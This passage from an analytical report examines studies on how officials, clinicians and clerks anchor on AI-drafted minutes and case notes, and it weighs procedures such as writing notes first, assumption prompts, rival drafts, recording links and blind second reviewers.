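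Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran the closest test for written work in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people documents of varying trustworthiness about a civic decision and asked them to write an essay recommending what to do. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

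With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot wrote better essays, though Zhi and colleagues describe this difference as a trend. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered the documents less well. With only 10 minutes, however, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they probably would not have noticed whether the chatbot had helped or hurt them.

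A rule to write first could therefore produce worse records in a rushed office. Participants in the experiment had documents and a chatbot to question, whereas officials work from memory of a meeting and correct a finished draft. Still, an official with seven minutes for a case note is closer to the 10-minute group.

A trial with clinicians provides a stronger objection to having people answer before they see the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on their own, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. The gap between 85% and 82% could be chance, but the group that saw the AI first did clearly better on the final diagnosis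 and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so clinicians who stayed closer to their first answers sometimes stayed closer to a wrong one.

A diagnosis can be right or wrong, but "agreed to proceed" and "deferred" can both be accurate accounts of the same meeting. Adopting the software's wording in such cases doesn't make the record more accurate, and it leaves out the clerk's own understanding of the meeting. For names, dates and missed points, Everett's result counts in favour of letting the draft come first.

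The trial also gives officials reason to be careful about giving their notes to the software. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that when the AI received the clinician's answers first, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when the AI answered first. The AI sometimes followed the clinician even when told to ignore the earlier answers.

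A clerk's note can guide the AI draft or serve as an independent check on it, but one copy can't easily do both. If the clerk types "no final decision yet" into the software, the draft will probably keep that framing, much as it does when a social worker dictates notes between visits. If the clerk instead withholds the note until the draft is ready, any difference between the two is informative because neither influenced the other.

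Writing a note before seeing the AI's draft doesn't protect an official's judgment if the official never uses the note. Every writer in Röttger's experiments had already written a paragraph on the same subject, and most still left the AI's paragraph unchanged. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded their own estimates before seeing an AI system's, then on average moved about halfway to it, and further under time pressure. The pathologists may have been right to move, since the AI's estimates gave them useful information, but an official who wrote "no final decision" shouldn't accept a minute that is halfway to "agreed". A note-first rule would need to require officials to mark each difference between their note and the draft, and decide which version is right.

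### When the note uses up the time saved

Whether an official has time to write a few lines before opening an AI draft, and then compare the two, depends on how much time the draft saves. In a hypothetical example, a clerk needs 60 minutes to write committee minutes alone and 25 to correct a draft, which leaves 35 minutes for these extra steps. A social worker needs 15 minutes to write a short case note alone and 10 to correct a draft, which leaves only 5.

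| Minutes | Committee minutes | Short case note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing alone | 60 | 15 |
| Correcting an AI draft | 25 | 10 |
| Time the draft saves | 35 | 5 |
| Writing a few lines first and comparing | 10 | 5 |
| Time still saved | 25 | 0 |

The clerk keeps most of the time the draft saves, while the social worker might as well write the note without software. If the clerk wrote full minutes first, the job would take at least 85 minutes, 25 more than without the draft. The rule saves time overall only when the note and the comparison together take less time than the draft saves.

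The benefits adjudicators in Colorado and the Dutch clinicians saved almost no time with AI drafts, so a manager who required either group to add a note would have to justify the extra work on the grounds that it improves quality.

The added time may be less than the example assumes, because thinking first can shorten the review. In Everett's trial, clinicians who worked out a complete answer before seeing the AI took 688 seconds per case on average, and those who saw the AI first took 631. The 57-second difference could be due to chance. Leaving out six people who had not followed the procedure raised it to 92 seconds, or about 15%.

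An imposed procedure can also fail for practical reasons. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap 30 minutes to write a one-page plan in pairs. Half the pairs used Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to talk the plan through on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript, so that the ideas came from people first. These pairs produced fewer and weaker documents.

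Of the 165 people in the second group whom the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the procedure as planned. The design was also weak, because one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the AI model that graded the documents was sensitive to their length. The experiment is better evidence of how hard the procedure is to enforce than of whether talking first helps.

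An office could limit the extra work by asking for a note only where the framing might be disputed. If three of the 12 items on the library committee's agenda were contentious, the clerk could spend two minutes writing a note on each of those before opening the draft. Even better, the chair could say at the meeting, "Staff will keep preparing the move, and we'll take the final vote next month." This takes seconds, and the recording then gives the software a person's framing to work from. All seven members can also object while they still remember the discussion.

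### Questions, gaps and rival drafts

Other procedures still have the AI write the first draft but interrupt the official's reading of it. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The software made a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

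The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an institution that chose safeguards by staff preference would probably have picked the less effective one.

For the library minutes, such a question might read, "This draft treats the silence after the chair's question as agreement. Was it?" It directs the clerk to one choice in one sentence, which a general warning doesn't do. Active review of faulty police reports may have helped for the same reason. But software can only flag assumptions it detects, and the clerk may assume that anything not flagged is sound.

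Leaving a gap in the draft goes further, because the official has to supply the words. Draft One leaves gaps only where a fact is missing. Software for minutes could list what people said and leave the decision line blank, even when it could fill it in. The clerk would then have to write "agreed to proceed", "deferred" or a phrase that fits better, which would take perhaps a minute per item.

The closest evidence gives only weak support for leaving the decision line blank. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong AI answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. People could check those solutions by following the steps, so the result may not apply to a decision line. The rest of the draft could also sway the clerk before they reach the blank. If it gives five favourable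 remarks and then one sentence on transport, the clerk may write "agreed".

Martin advises lawyers to ask for several framings before drafting, and officials could similarly be given two contrasting drafts. A clerk who sees "agreed to proceed" beside "deferred" learns immediately that the wording is a choice. Experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it, and a second draft would supply some arguments against the first.

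Wang and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to show the drafts side by side, since an AI summary that people read second did not displace the impression they had already formed. A second 600-word draft would take about three minutes to read, and much less if the software showed only the lines that differed. But the official would still be choosing between the software's accounts rather than recalling the meeting, and both drafts might leave out the older users.

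### Links to the recording

A draft could link each sentence to the part of the recording it came from, to make checking easy enough that people do it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Listening to a two-hour meeting again does not meet that condition, but following 15 links to 20-second passages takes five minutes.

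US courts often grant a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in Los Angeles, which found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% needed other corrections before judgment. These results suggest that people can miss many problems even without AI.

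The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and shows the user quotations and tables from the case file. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. The students had more time than court staff do. The test compared this assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the quotations.

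Links from the draft to the recording work well for catching invented details. A social worker who clicks on a false report of suicidal thoughts will hear that nobody said it. Links help much less with framing, because "agreed to proceed" could link to the chair telling staff to carry on and "deferred" could link to the chair putting off the vote, so either wording would appear to be supported. A list of the passages in the recording that no sentence in the draft draws on might be more useful for checking framing. It would include the question about the older users.

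### A reviewer who has not seen the draft

Institutions often add a second reviewer to important documents, but a manager who reads the clerk's edited minutes starts from the same framing as the clerk. The pairs of reviewers who checked Consult's themes had the same problem. A blind test like the Department for Transport's avoids it.

The same principle would work for minutes. Before anyone sees the draft, the clerk could email one committee member to ask what the committee decided and what is still open, which would take the member a minute or two to answer. If the member replies "nothing final until we hear about transport" and the draft reads "agreed to proceed", the clerk has a reason to check that wording.

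The benefit of a second person's check depends on the two people making different mistakes. Suppose a clerk would miss 60 of 100 slanted drafts, and a member who hasn't seen the drafts would also fail to expose 60. If their failures are unrelated, only 36 drafts get past both. If the member instead reads the edited minutes and finds them persuasive for the same reasons the clerk did, the number might stay close to 60.

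A home visit usually has no second witness, so an independent account would require someone else to listen to the recording and write a separate note. That could take 75 minutes for an hour's visit. A council couldn't do this for every note, but doing it for one in 25 would take an average of three minutes per note, less than the five minutes the social worker in the example spent writing a few lines and comparing them. Managers could use the sample to see whether the team's notes tend to understate people's difficulties, but it would help Mrs Smith directly only if her note was chosen.
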